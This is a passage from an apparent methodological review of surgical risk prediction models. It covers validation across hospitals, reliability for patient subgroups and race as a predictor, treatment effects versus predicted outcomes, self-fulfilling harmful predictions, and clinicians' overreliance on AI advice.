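### What can a validation prove?

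Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this variation. In "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" (*BMC Medicine*, 2023), Van Calster and colleagues argue, like Collins and colleagues, that no study can prove a model valid everywhere, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They want researchers to do more validation in more places and to report the variation between places as a finding in its own right.

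Youssef and colleagues went further in *Nature Medicine* the same year, proposing to replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. On this view, a hospital in Leeds learns little from a test in Boston, because a model that fails in Boston may still work well in Leeds. Even a model that works in both may stop working a year later. Software engineers already monitor other machine-learning systems this way after release.

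The SORG results support the premise of this argument. The model was right on average in Iowa but far too pessimistic in Japan, and a hospital in a third country could learn what to expect only from its own data.

Rockenschaub and colleagues argue for keeping external validation. Developers rarely intend a model for only one hospital, so it makes sense to judge it by its accuracy across the hospitals that might use it. Without external tests, a loss of accuracy at other hospitals would go unnoticed. External tests also help hospitals choose between models. For example, a surgeon with twelve models for spinal metastases can use published evidence to discard the weaker ones instead of testing all twelve on local patients.

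The strongest practical objection to relying on local validation is that it requires many patients. By the formula given earlier for the ratio of observed to predicted complications, a hospital with a complication rate of 8% would need about 4,400 patients to measure that ratio to within 10%. At 500 relevant operations a year, this would take almost nine years, by which time the hospital's surgery and patients might have changed. A large hospital testing a model for all types of surgery can manage this, but the specialist units that produce many of the small models can't. A less precise check could still reveal a gross error, such as predicting only a third of the complications that occur, but not the kind of error that changes a patient's predicted risk from 17% to 23%.

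External tests often reuse the same few datasets. Of the 84 intensive care studies with an external test, 83% used one or both of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU. Eight of the nine knee studies used the same second dataset. Repeated tests on these datasets show little about how a model would perform at an ordinary hospital, and developers may come to favour methods that happen to suit the datasets.

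Youssef and colleagues seem to go too far in proposing to replace external validation with local validation, because the two serve different purposes. External tests at varied hospitals show how widely a model's performance ranges, and a local test shows where in that range one hospital falls. The less local data a hospital has, the more it must rely on the range. If the range is as wide as SORG's, a small hospital has no good way of knowing whether the model's predicted risks are accurate for its patients. Hospitals could reduce the problem by publishing their local checks, including the unfavourable ones, so that a unit with 40 operations a year could look for results from similar units.

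## Are predictions equally reliable for all groups of patients?

A model's predictions can be right on average for a hospital's patients but badly wrong for some of them. Suppose a hospital operates on 3,000 patients. The complication rate is 24% in a group of 300 and 14% among the other 2,700. A model that gives both groups an average risk of 15% will predict 450 complications, exactly the number that occur. On average, its predictions are only one percentage point too high for the larger group, but nine points too low for the smaller one. Comparing the total numbers of predicted and actual complications can't reveal these errors.

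Most research on unequal reliability looks at race, sex, age or income, but a model's predictions can also be less reliable for a particular diagnosis or type of operation.

### Why a model can fail one group

The simplest reason predictions can be less reliable for one group is that the development data contain few of its members. Training finds the weights that best fit all the patients together, so a group of 300 has little influence alongside 2,700 others. If a predictor is related to the outcome differently in the small group, the weights will mostly reflect the relationship in the large one.

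Predictors sometimes work differently in different groups of patients. *Racial differences in inflammation and outcomes of aging among kidney transplant candidates* found that high levels of interleukin-6, a blood marker of inflammation, were associated with a 58% higher risk of frailty in patients who were not African American. In African American patients, the increase was only 18%, which could have been chance. A model with a single weight for this marker would probably be wrong for one group or both. Frailty scores may have a similar problem. *Racial differences in phenotypic frailty assessment among general thoracic surgery patients* found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to count as frail, because of differences in activity and walking speed. The researchers question whether the score measures frailty accurately in everyone.

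The data used to develop a model include only people who had an operation. *Should We Rely on AI to Help Avoid Bias in Patient Selection* (Binkley, Kemp and Scully, 2022) discusses surgeons who overestimate the risk for some patients because of the patients' race or income, and so don't offer them major cancer or heart surgery. If surgeons operate on only the healthiest members of a group, the group's past results will look better than a typical member could expect. Poor care after the operation has the opposite effect, and the model will attribute the extra complications to the patients.

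Finally, a hospital can record only the complications it hears about. If patients from a poor district tend to go elsewhere when a wound becomes infected, or don't seek care at all, the hospital's records will show fewer infections than occurred. The model will then underestimate these patients' risk, and testing it on the same hospital's records won't reveal the error. Missing predictor data can also make predictions less reliable. Ren and colleagues found that MySurgeryRisk was less reliable for patients transferred from other facilities, probably because some of their earlier records had not come with them.

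### What 30 patients can show

In a typical small dataset of 300 patients, a group that makes up 10% has 30 members. If 5 of them have a complication, the observed rate is 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 34%. Average predicted risks of 8% and 33% would both be compatible with that result. Discrimination is no easier to check, because with so few patients and complications, a measured AUROC of 0.75 is compatible with anything from guessing to a perfect model.

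In the earlier validation example, the hospital needed around 2,180 patients to check the number of predicted complications to within about 10%. To check it as precisely for this group alone, the hospital would need records on about 21,800 patients in all.

Researchers often merge small groups of patients to get a larger sample. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), which analysed a model used to decide on hospital transfers during the COVID-19 pandemic, warns that this can hide differences in error rates between the groups.

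### Heart surgery patients in Dutch intensive care

Predictions can be poor even for a large group of patients. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) studied 44,837 intensive care patients at three Dutch hospitals. Its XGBoost models predicted whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. About half the patients at Amsterdam University Medical Center and at OLVG, a teaching hospital, had undergone heart surgery. The third hospital, Maasstad, doesn't perform it.

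The team built one model for each of the three hospitals and a fourth from pooled OLVG and Maasstad data, then tested all four on Amsterdam patients. The table compares the average predicted risks with the actual outcomes.

| Source of the model | Heart surgery patients | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 3.2% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Maasstad | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| OLVG | 8.5% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
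| OLVG and Maasstad pooled | 6.8% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| *Observed rate* | *2.2%* | *9.2%* | *5.9%* |

The outside models overestimated the risk for heart surgery patients about three- to fourfold. The Maasstad model's average prediction looks acceptable, at 6.8% against an actual rate of 5.9%, only because its predictions were too high for one group and too low for the other. Amsterdam's own model was almost exact on average but still overestimated the risk for heart surgery patients by nearly 50%.

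To fix this, the hospital would have to recalibrate the model separately for heart surgery patients and for other patients. Ordinary recalibration would lower every patient's odds by the same factor. If that brought the overall average down from 8.1% to 5.9%, the average prediction for heart surgery patients would fall from 6.8% to about 4.9%, still more than double the observed rate, and the average for the other patients would fall from a correct 9.3% to about 6.8%.

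Among Amsterdam's heart surgery patients, the OLVG model's predictions were nearly four times too high, yet its AUROC was 0.76, almost the same as the local model's 0.77. For all patients together, the gap was wider, at 0.71 versus 0.77. The overall AUROC also depends on ranking heart surgery patients below the others, and the OLVG model's predictions for the two groups were too close together.

Since OLVG had plenty of heart surgery patients, a shortage of data can't explain its model's errors. Dam and colleagues point to differences in practice. OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive techniques, and each hospital follows its own strict protocol for moving these patients in and out of intensive care. (The team deliberately left the models uncalibrated to see how much adjustment they would need, so a hospital that prepared a model properly should see smaller errors.)

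### Results by race, sex and age

Studies of surgical models seldom report how well the models perform in different groups of patients. *Global performance of machine learning models to predict all-cause mortality* (Delpino, Pimenta and colleagues) reviewed 88 studies, not all of them surgical, and found that fewer than 10% analysed subgroups with equity in mind. *Assessment of Racial Bias within the Risk Analysis Index of Frailty* (Jacobs, Hausmann and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers rarely test patient risk measures for racial bias. Magouliotis and colleagues say that machine-learning studies in heart surgery rarely check calibration within subgroups.

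Sometimes the data don't allow researchers to check whether predictions are equally reliable for all groups. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that American databases misclassify race most often for Asian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Hispanic patients, and that a large national database of hospital stays dropped race from its 2023 release.

Where results by group exist, the models often rank patients by risk about equally well in each group. *Predicting outcomes following lower extremity open revascularization using machine learning*, on surgery for blocked leg arteries, reports AUROCs of 0.93 for both White and non-White patients, 0.94 for men and 0.93 for women. Three similar models also had nearly the same AUROC in every group: 0.92 to 0.95 in *Predicting outcomes following endovascular aortoiliac revascularization using machine learning*,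 0.89 to 0.91 in *Predicting 1-year successful clinical use of an arteriovenous access for hemodialysis*, and 0.93 to 0.95 in *Predicting lack of clinical improvement following varicose vein ablation using machine learning*. The last two also compared rural with urban patients and poorer areas with richer ones. But AUROC measures only ranking, and a merged category such as "non-White" can hide differences between the groups within it.

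Evidence on the best-known general tools is thin. MySurgeryRisk performed slightly better for women, younger patients and patients who were not African American. Ren and colleagues compared AUROCs, error rates and the Brier score, which combines discrimination and calibration, but did not compare calibration separately. Maurer, Chetlur and colleagues (2023) found that POTTER, a decision-tree tool for emergency surgery, predicted deaths in hospital highly accurately among older patients up to the age of 85. *Predictive validity of the ACS-NSQIP surgical risk calculator in geriatric patients* tested the American NSQIP calculator on elderly Chinese patients having lower back surgery. The calculator did worse there. It was not useful for predicting complications, though it may have been moderately accurate for deaths. The patients' age, the country or the type of operation could each explain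 the poorer performance.

Ahmed also describes a study by Lucas and colleagues of 112,077 bowel cancer patients in the NSQIP registry. The AUROCs and error rates of all four of their readmission models differed between racial groups. Lucas and colleagues then applied the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law, which flags a model if one group receives favourable predictions much less often than another. Only the category "Other", which made up under 6% of the patients, failed this test. The rule seems a poor fit for medicine, because groups with different risks ought to receive different predictions.

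The most detailed results come from Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They used records of 4,230 Californians to predict whether bowel cancer would return within three years of surgery. Without race as a predictor, the model had a calibration slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 for Black patients, so its predictions for high-risk Black patients were too low. Yet the AUROC was highest for Black patients (0.79), so a team that checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the model worked best for them.

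### Should race be a predictor?

Some surgical calculators use the patient's race as an input. In 2020, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator estimated the risk of dying from a coronary bypass at 0.492% for a low-risk White patient and 0.586% for a Black patient with otherwise identical details.

The main argument for including race as a predictor is accuracy. If outcomes differ between racial groups for reasons the other predictors miss, leaving race out makes the predictions wrong for some patients, and minorities are likely to be affected most. Opponents reply that race is a social category that stands in for unmeasured factors such as poverty, discrimination and the quality of local hospitals. They argue that including it means judging patients by their group's average, and that the results of past unequal care can become a reason to treat future patients differently.

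Khor and colleagues tested both versions, using a decision threshold of 5% for closer follow-up.

| Group | Missed recurrences, race left out | Missed recurrences, race included | False alarms, race left out | False alarms, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

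Including race brought the slope for Black patients down to 1.09 and reduced missed recurrences in all three minority groups. It also gave those groups more false alarms and widened the gap between the best and worst groups from 6 percentage points to 18. Khor and colleagues correctly conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, but their net benefit results are mixed. Including race helped Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly hurt White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely had a higher net benefit than using either version of the model. Small numbers also make the comparison less certain. The Asian group had only about 61 recurrences, so the fall in missed recurrences from 10.0% to 1.6% is a change from roughly six patients to one.

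Building a separate model for each group made predictions worse. The AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients, most likely because each model was trained on so few patients.

Part of the conflict is mathematical. Cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients and 9.5% of White patients, so a well-calibrated model will tend to put a larger share of Black patients above the 5% threshold, including a larger share of those whose cancer never comes back. Ahmed cites proofs that when groups have different underlying rates, no imperfect model can be calibrated within each group and also have equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. One technique equalizes one of these error rates by ignoring the model's predictions for randomly chosen patients in the better-served group, which is hard to defend to those patients.

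Whether a model should include race depends largely on what a high predicted risk leads to. In Khor and colleagues' study it leads to extra tests, so a false alarm does little harm and including race looks reasonable. The case for including race is much weaker when surgeons use the prediction to decide whether to operate, because a higher predicted risk could steer Black patients away from surgery that would help them. Binkley and colleagues describe the same harm from surgeons' own judgements.

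A model may still be able to infer race from other data after race is removed from its list of predictors. Ahmed cites research in which neural networks identified patients' self-reported race from medical images with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.99. It is less clear whether blood tests and diagnoses reveal as much. A better long-term solution is to measure the factors that race stands in for, but about 90% of the models that Delpino and colleagues reviewed included no social variables.

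### Sample sizes for precise predictions within groups

The usual sample size criteria apply to the whole population. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, offer a way to check before a study starts whether predictions will be precise enough for each group. Researchers choose the main predictors, describe how common each combination of values is, and write down a plausible formula for the risk. They can then estimate how uncertain any patient's prediction will be:

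variance of the patient's predicted log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Here n is the number of patients in the development data, x is the list of this patient's predictor values, and I is a matrix that measures how much information an average patient's record provides about the model's weights. The variance is larger for patients with unusual combinations of values, so two people with the same risk can have intervals of very different widths. Halving the width of an interval on the log-odds scale takes four times as many patients.

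One example is the prediction of kidney injury in an American intensive care dataset in which 72% of patients were White and about 2% Asian. With ethnicity as a predictor, the standard sample-size criteria required 795 patients, only about 20 of whom would be Asian. The average 95% interval would be 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients, 29 for Hispanic patients and 35 for Asian patients. The average across all patients, 17 points, obscures these differences because most patients are White. Narrowing the average interval for Asian patients to 13 points would take very roughly seven times as many patients, or 5,800.

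Without ethnicity in the model, the minimum sample size was 511 patients, and the average interval was 17 points wide for both White and Asian patients. The calculation assumes that the model is correct, so equal intervals don't show that the model is fairer. If ethnicity does affect the risk, leaving it out can make predictions for Asian patients consistently wrong, even if they are as stable as everyone else's. Riley and colleagues say that precision is only one aspect of fairness.

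Not every group needs narrow intervals. In a second example, on foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the standard minimum sample size was 453 patients. With that many, people with a true risk of 49% had an interval of 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients. The researchers considered 453 enough because doctors would start preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, so people with a risk anywhere in that interval would get it. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the researchers would have wanted about 1,224 patients.

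Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to continuous outcomes, which would include pain or function scores. But the method relies on a large-sample approximation, so it is least dependable when there are few patients or events. In their 2026 framework, Riley and colleagues recommend using it to compare many possible sample sizes quickly, then checking a few of them by full simulation.

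## Does a predicted outcome tell the surgeon which treatment to choose?

Even a precise, well-calibrated prediction of how a patient will do after an operation is only half of what a surgeon needs to choose a treatment. The surgeon and the patient also need to know how the patient would do without surgery. The difference is the treatment effect:

treatment effect = chance of success with surgery − chance of success without surgery

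Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of success with surgery and an 80% chance without it, while another has a 60% chance with surgery and a 20% chance without it. A model that predicts success after surgery ranks the first patient higher. But the operation adds only 10 percentage points to the first patient's chances and 40 to the second's.

Gains of that size do occur. *Perils and progress in epilepsy surgery utilization* (Englot, 2026) describes three randomised trials that compared epilepsy surgery with continued medication. In a Canadian trial of 80 adults, 58% of the surgical group were free of seizures that impair awareness after a year, compared with 8% of the medication group. The figures were 11 of 15 patients and none of 23 in an American trial, and 77% and 7% in an Indian trial of 116 children and adolescents. Surgery could therefore still be the better choice for a child whose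 predicted chance of becoming seizure-free after it is 45%, well below the 67% average at the London centre. If the child's chance on medication is close to 7%, surgery would raise it about sixfold.

It is also a mistake to assume that the patients with the worst outlook always gain the most, as *Beyond Recanalization*, a review of stroke treatment, warns. The evidence from heart surgery is mixed. The STICHES trial compared bypass surgery plus medication with medication alone in 1,212 patients with weak hearts and narrowed coronary arteries. According to *Role of Coronary Revascularization in Patients with Ischemic Heart Disease*, surgery lowered the death rate by 16% over about ten years. *Phenomapping the Response of Patients With Ischemic Cardiomyopathy With Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Satish, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) sorted these patients into four groups. The death rate in the highest-risk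 group was twice that in the lowest, but the study found no sign that the relative effect of surgery differed between groups.

If the same 16% reduction applies to everyone, surgery lowers a 20% ten-year risk of death by about 3 percentage points and a 50% risk by about 6. That would support the view in *Myocardial Viability Testing in the Management of Ischemic Heart Failure* that the highest-risk patients benefit more. However, the highest-risk group had only 65 patients in the main analysis, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Deaths from heart disease were also higher in the surgical group early on, so a patient who is unlikely to live for several years may face the danger of surgery without living long enough to benefit.

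### The patients surgeons turned away

The data used to develop surgical models usually include only people who had the operation, sometimes because no other data exist. *Algorithm Versus Expert*, a study of surgery for a trapped nerve at the wrist, included only patients already scheduled for the operation, because they were the only ones for whom the clinics had symptom scores at the right times.

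The predictions therefore apply to patients whom surgeons judged suitable for surgery. Two women may have the same age, diagnosis and blood results, but a surgeon may turn one away because she can barely cross the room. If nobody records her difficulty walking, the model gives both women the same risk, based on the outcomes of patients like the fitter one.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, found this problem in well-known models. The developers of the original EuroSCORE used only patients who had undergone heart surgery, although others suggested using the score to help decide whether to operate. The researchers also cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who received ECMO, yet 11 stated that their main aim was to inform the decision to start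 it.

How much this matters depends on how many patients surgeons turn away. *A Prediction Model for Severe Complications after Elective Colorectal Cancer Surgery* cites Dutch figures showing that, among patients over 70, 5% of those with colon cancer and 20% of those with rectal cancer do not have surgery. The proportion varies more for emergency bowel surgery. *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS®) Society Consensus Guidelines for Emergency Laparotomy* describes one hospital where 32% of eligible patients did not have the operation and a Danish hospital where the figure was 8.3%. A model trained only on patients who had surgery would therefore leave out about a third of eligible patients at the first hospital, but fewer than a tenth at the Danish one.

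*2026 Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (Loh, Price and colleagues, 2026) covers 943 people at 91 British hospitals who met the criteria for emergency bowel surgery but did not have it. The audit's risk score put their median risk of death with surgery at 41.0%. Without surgery, 80.2% died within 30 days. Hospitals listed a high risk score as a reason for not operating in 52.0% of cases, usually along with other reasons such as frailty or several serious illnesses.

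These figures don't show that surgery would have halved the deaths. The score was developed on patients whom surgeons had accepted, and those they refused were probably sicker in ways the score doesn't measure. About 12% had disease that surgeons considered inoperable. Mathiszig-Lee, Catling and colleagues (2022), in *Highlighting uncertainty in clinical risk prediction*, advise caution when using the calculator for patients who may not have surgery, since nobody has validated it in them. It would be even less informative to compare the 80.2% with the 8.1% of surgical patients in the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit who died within 30 days, because surgeons chose the two groups to be different.

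Still, the audit shows why a surgeon can't choose a treatment from a high predicted risk alone. Surgery with a 41% risk of death could be much better than no surgery for a patient who will almost certainly die without it. It could also be the wrong option for someone who doesn't want it, and 10.2% of these patients had declined the operation.

### A model that harms patients as its AUROC rises

A hospital that refuses surgery to patients with poor predicted outcomes can make those predictions look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if it makes outcomes worse for a group of patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

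Suppose a hospital operates on all 1,000 patients with a certain condition. Surgery has a 90% chance of success for 800 of them and a 60% chance for the other 200. Without surgery, those 200 would have only a 20% chance of success. A model correctly predicts each patient's chance of success with surgery. The hospital then starts refusing surgery to anyone whose predicted chance is below 70%.

| | Successes among the 800 | Successes among the 200 | Total failures | AUROC |
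|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has surgery | 720 | 120 | 160 | 0.68 |
| Rule in force | 720 | 40 | 240 | 0.81 |

The rule causes 80 more failures, but it also raises the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.81. The model ranks patients better because the rule worsens outcomes in the group that was already doing worse. With only two predicted values, the AUROC is the average of the share of all failures that occur in the low-prediction group and the share of all successes that occur in the high-prediction group. These shares were 50% and 86% before the rule, and 67% and 95% after it.

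van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this must happen in a simple setting, with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and a single yes-or-no predictor. The mix of patients has to stay the same. If clinicians used to treat everyone, the treatment helps both groups, and the new rule withholds it from the group with the poorer prediction, then the model is certain to be both harmful and self-fulfilling. This is true whatever its AUROC was beforehand, so a good result in an external validation offers no protection. In the researchers' simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

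A model's AUROC can fall because clinicians use its predictions to prevent complications. Suppose 800 patients have a 5% risk of complications and 200 have a 25% risk, and a hospital uses the model to identify the 200 and give them extra care that cuts their risk to 10%. There are 30 fewer complications, but the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.57 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might withdraw a model that was helping its patients.

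Calibration is more revealing, because in the surgical example the model predicted a 60% success rate for the 200 patients and only 20% now succeed. But the staff might attribute this to ordinary changes in performance over time and recalibrate the model to predict 20%, which would make the refusals look justified. van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, using it has changed nobody's chances. Either patients get the same treatment as before, or treatment has changed only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it.

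The error can last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, which might exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. That would slow the feedback, but a hospital that always follows its rule has no new results from treating the excluded patients to use instead.

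Monitoring therefore has to cover which patients receive the treatment and how each group fares, as well as the model's accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model can mislead, because other aspects of care change too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the model.

The proof doesn't cover most real surgical decisions, because surgeons seldom operate on everyone, models have many predictors, and few hospitals refuse surgery by a fixed cut-off. The harm also depends on whether surgery helps. If the 200 patients did just as well without it, the same rule would spare them a useless operation, and the AUROC would still be 0.68. But the hospital can't tell in advance whether surgery helps these patients, because its model was trained only on patients who had surgery.

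### Estimating the outcome under each treatment

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure the effect of surgery. Patients are assigned to treatments at random, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. A trial's main result is an average effect, but researchers can also use its data to predict each patient's outcome under either treatment.

The SYNTAX score II 2020 predicts the risk of death for patients with narrowed coronary arteries, both with bypass surgery and with stents, which hold an artery open without major surgery. *10 Years of SYNTAX* describes how researchers built the score from a trial that compared the two treatments. *Treatment recommendation based on SYNTAX score 2020* gives the example of a 74-year-old man whose predicted risk of dying within ten years was 42.7% with stents and 27.4% with bypass surgery. The difference of 15.3 percentage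 points favours surgery. He could not have chosen between the treatments knowing only the 27.4% risk.

This score also predicted outcomes reasonably well outside the original trial. In a Japanese registry, its C-index (the equivalent of the AUROC for survival times) was 0.72 and its calibration slope was 0.92. Among patients for whom it predicted a five-year difference of less than 4.5 points, the observed difference was 2.1 points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.4). But doctors in the registry chose the treatments, so this is weaker evidence about the treatment effect than another randomised trial would be.

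Few operations have a trial large enough for such a model. The largest of the three epilepsy trials had only 116 patients. Finding out whether an effect varies between patients takes more of them than measuring the average effect. A trial needs about four times as many patients to measure the difference in effect between two equal halves as precisely as it measures the overall effect, because each half has half the data and the errors of both halves add up.

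Most teams therefore have to use ordinary hospital records. *Estimating the effect size of surgery to improve walking in children*, a study of cerebral palsy, built one model of how a child's walking changes with surgery and another of how it changes without. For one child, the models predicted some improvement without surgery and more with it. The child did not have the operation, which the researchers concluded was probably under-treatment. Another child also had no surgery and improved more than predicted.

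Adding treatment to a model as a predictor doesn't show how the treatment would change a patient's outcome. van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes into PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke risk. Her predicted five-year risk was 15% if she took blood pressure medication and 11% if she didn't. The medication almost certainly doesn't cause the extra risk. Doctors prescribe it to people who are already more likely to become ill, and the model doesn't include all the reasons they are at higher risk.

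To estimate treatment effects from records, researchers have to make assumptions that the data can't fully confirm:

- The records contain every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If surgeons never operate on very frail patients, their records can't show what surgery would do for them.
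- "Surgery" in the records means the same operation that the new patient would have.
- One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This can fail if both need the last intensive care bed.

The first assumption is especially doubtful in surgery. *Causal Forests Versus Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighting* explains that the choice of treatment also depends on the surgeon's expertise and the hospital's policies, which can themselves affect the outcome. *Concomitant acromioplasty is associated with enhanced structural healing* applied three machine-learning methods to the records of 716 patients who had a torn shoulder tendon repaired. With all three methods, shaving bone from the shoulder blade in addition to the repair was associated with a failure rate 7 to 11 percentage points lower. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because an unrecorded reason for choosing the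 extra procedure could bias all three results in the same way.

Randomisation removes that problem, but individual effects remain hard to estimate. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin for stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. One method, the causal forest, repeatedly splits patients into groups to find those in which the treatment works differently. None of the methods was consistently reliable, even when trained and tested on patients from the same trial.

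Aspirin was a hard test because it prevented death or dependency in only about 13 of every 1,000 patients, which left little variation in benefit to detect. Epilepsy surgery has a far larger effect, so the methods might do better there. But no surgical trial mentioned here had anywhere near 20,000 patients, so surgeons should be wary of any claim that software can calculate one patient's benefit from a few hundred records.

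### When one risk is enough

A single prediction can sometimes settle a treatment decision. Van Geloven and colleagues describe two such cases. A patient who will probably do well without treatment doesn't need it, and a patient who will do badly even with treatment may reasonably decline it. A model trained on surgical patients can help only in the second case. The predicted result also has to be so poor that the alternative could hardly be worse, which was not true of the 200 patients with a 60% chance of success.

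Defenders of plain risk estimates reply that the estimates have many uses besides deciding whether to operate. *Preoperative risk stratification tools*, a British evidence review, says that an objective estimate helps clinicians discuss a case with colleagues. Mathiszig-Lee and colleagues describe an imaginary 81-year-old man with a blocked bowel whose surgeons have already decided to operate. The existing calculator gives him a 4.4% risk of death, just below the 5% threshold for high risk, and he later needs a week of unplanned critical care. A more accurate, higher estimate could have prompted the hospital to reserve a bed and have senior doctors supervise the operation.

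This reply is convincing when the patient is going to have surgery anyway and the prediction leads to extra care that is unlikely to do harm. It is much weaker when a hospital uses a low predicted risk to justify withholding care. In a well-known pneumonia study that van Geloven and colleagues discuss, patients with asthma had a low predicted risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the care that kept them alive. Surgical patients with severe heart disease could have a low predicted risk for the same reason, if they have always gone to intensive care after their operations. When intensive care beds are scarce, a hospital also needs to know which patients would benefit most from one, and that depends on treatment effects.

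Predictions are also useful for consent, since patients should know the risks before they agree to an operation. But a patient told only that surgery has a 15% risk of complications has nothing to compare that risk with. The surgeon also has to explain, using trials or other evidence, what is likely to happen without the operation, or say that nobody knows. This conversation doesn't always happen. In one in five decisions not to perform emergency bowel surgery, neither the patient nor their relatives took part, according to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* (2026).

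## Do clinicians follow predictions that are wrong?

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts a 5% risk of complications for a man who can barely climb onto the examination couch. A surgeon who would otherwise have booked an intensive care bed trusts the prediction and sends him to an ordinary ward. This is overreliance, which means following a tool's output when it is wrong and the clinician could have done better without it. Underreliance means ignoring a tool's output when it is right and would have improved the decision.

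Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one cause of overreliance. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Overreliance can also come from a sensible habit of deferring to a more accurate tool. If a tool is right 91% of the time and a junior doctor 79% of the time, the doctor will usually do better by deferring to it, but will sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

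Most experiments on this question concern diagnosis, usually from an X-ray or scan, rather than predictions of surgical outcomes. In a few experiments, surgeons saw risk estimates, but none of the estimates were deliberately wrong.

### Counting changes of mind

To detect overreliance, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided alone. They record the clinician's judgement without advice, show advice that is sometimes wrong, and record the judgement again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that this method can measure reliance only when the first judgement and the advice differ. If they agree, the clinician has no reason to change, and researchers cannot tell whether the advice had any influence.

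A team in Beijing used this approach in 2023 to study the diagnosis of torn knee ligaments. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI tool and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. This gave 8,000 pairs of readings. The table shows the pairs in which either the clinician's unaided reading or the tool was right, but not both.

| Clinician alone | Tool | Clinician with the tool | What happened | Share of all pairs |
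|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 1.7% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly ignored the tool | 5.3% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly followed the tool | 10.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 0.3% |

Clinicians corrected 97% of their wrong answers when the tool was right. They also changed about 24% of their right answers to wrong ones when the tool was wrong. Because the tool was right far more often than it was wrong, the helpful changes (833) outnumbered the harmful ones (132), and average accuracy rose from 87% to 96%.

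Some of the 132 harmful changes may have had nothing to do with the tool. In 0.8% of pairs, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the tool was wrong. The tool's advice can't easily explain these corrections, so the clinicians were probably inconsistent on difficult scans, and that inconsistency would also have caused some of the harmful changes.

The tool misled more experienced clinicians less often, but it also corrected them less often. It misled each sports medicine expert 1.6 times on average, compared with 4.5 times for each orthopaedic surgeon without sports medicine training. It corrected each expert 4.4 times on average, compared with 36.1 times for each of the other surgeons. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the tool had misled them, so a hospital can't measure overreliance by asking its staff.

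The Beijing team used a real tool's mistakes. Other researchers invent the mistakes, which lets them choose how many there are, but a ridiculous suggestion would test very little. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency care with 35 clinicians, the simulated tool was 75% accurate and gave its wrong recommendations on borderline decisions. With treatment decisions, doctors may also disagree about which advice is wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive care doctors examined a mannequin with a simulated infection and chose a dose of fluids and drugs. The researchers first tested their scenarios on other doctors, who agreed with the labels of "safe" and "unsafe" advice 93% of the time.

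### Wrong advice about images

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes the best-known experiment, from 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

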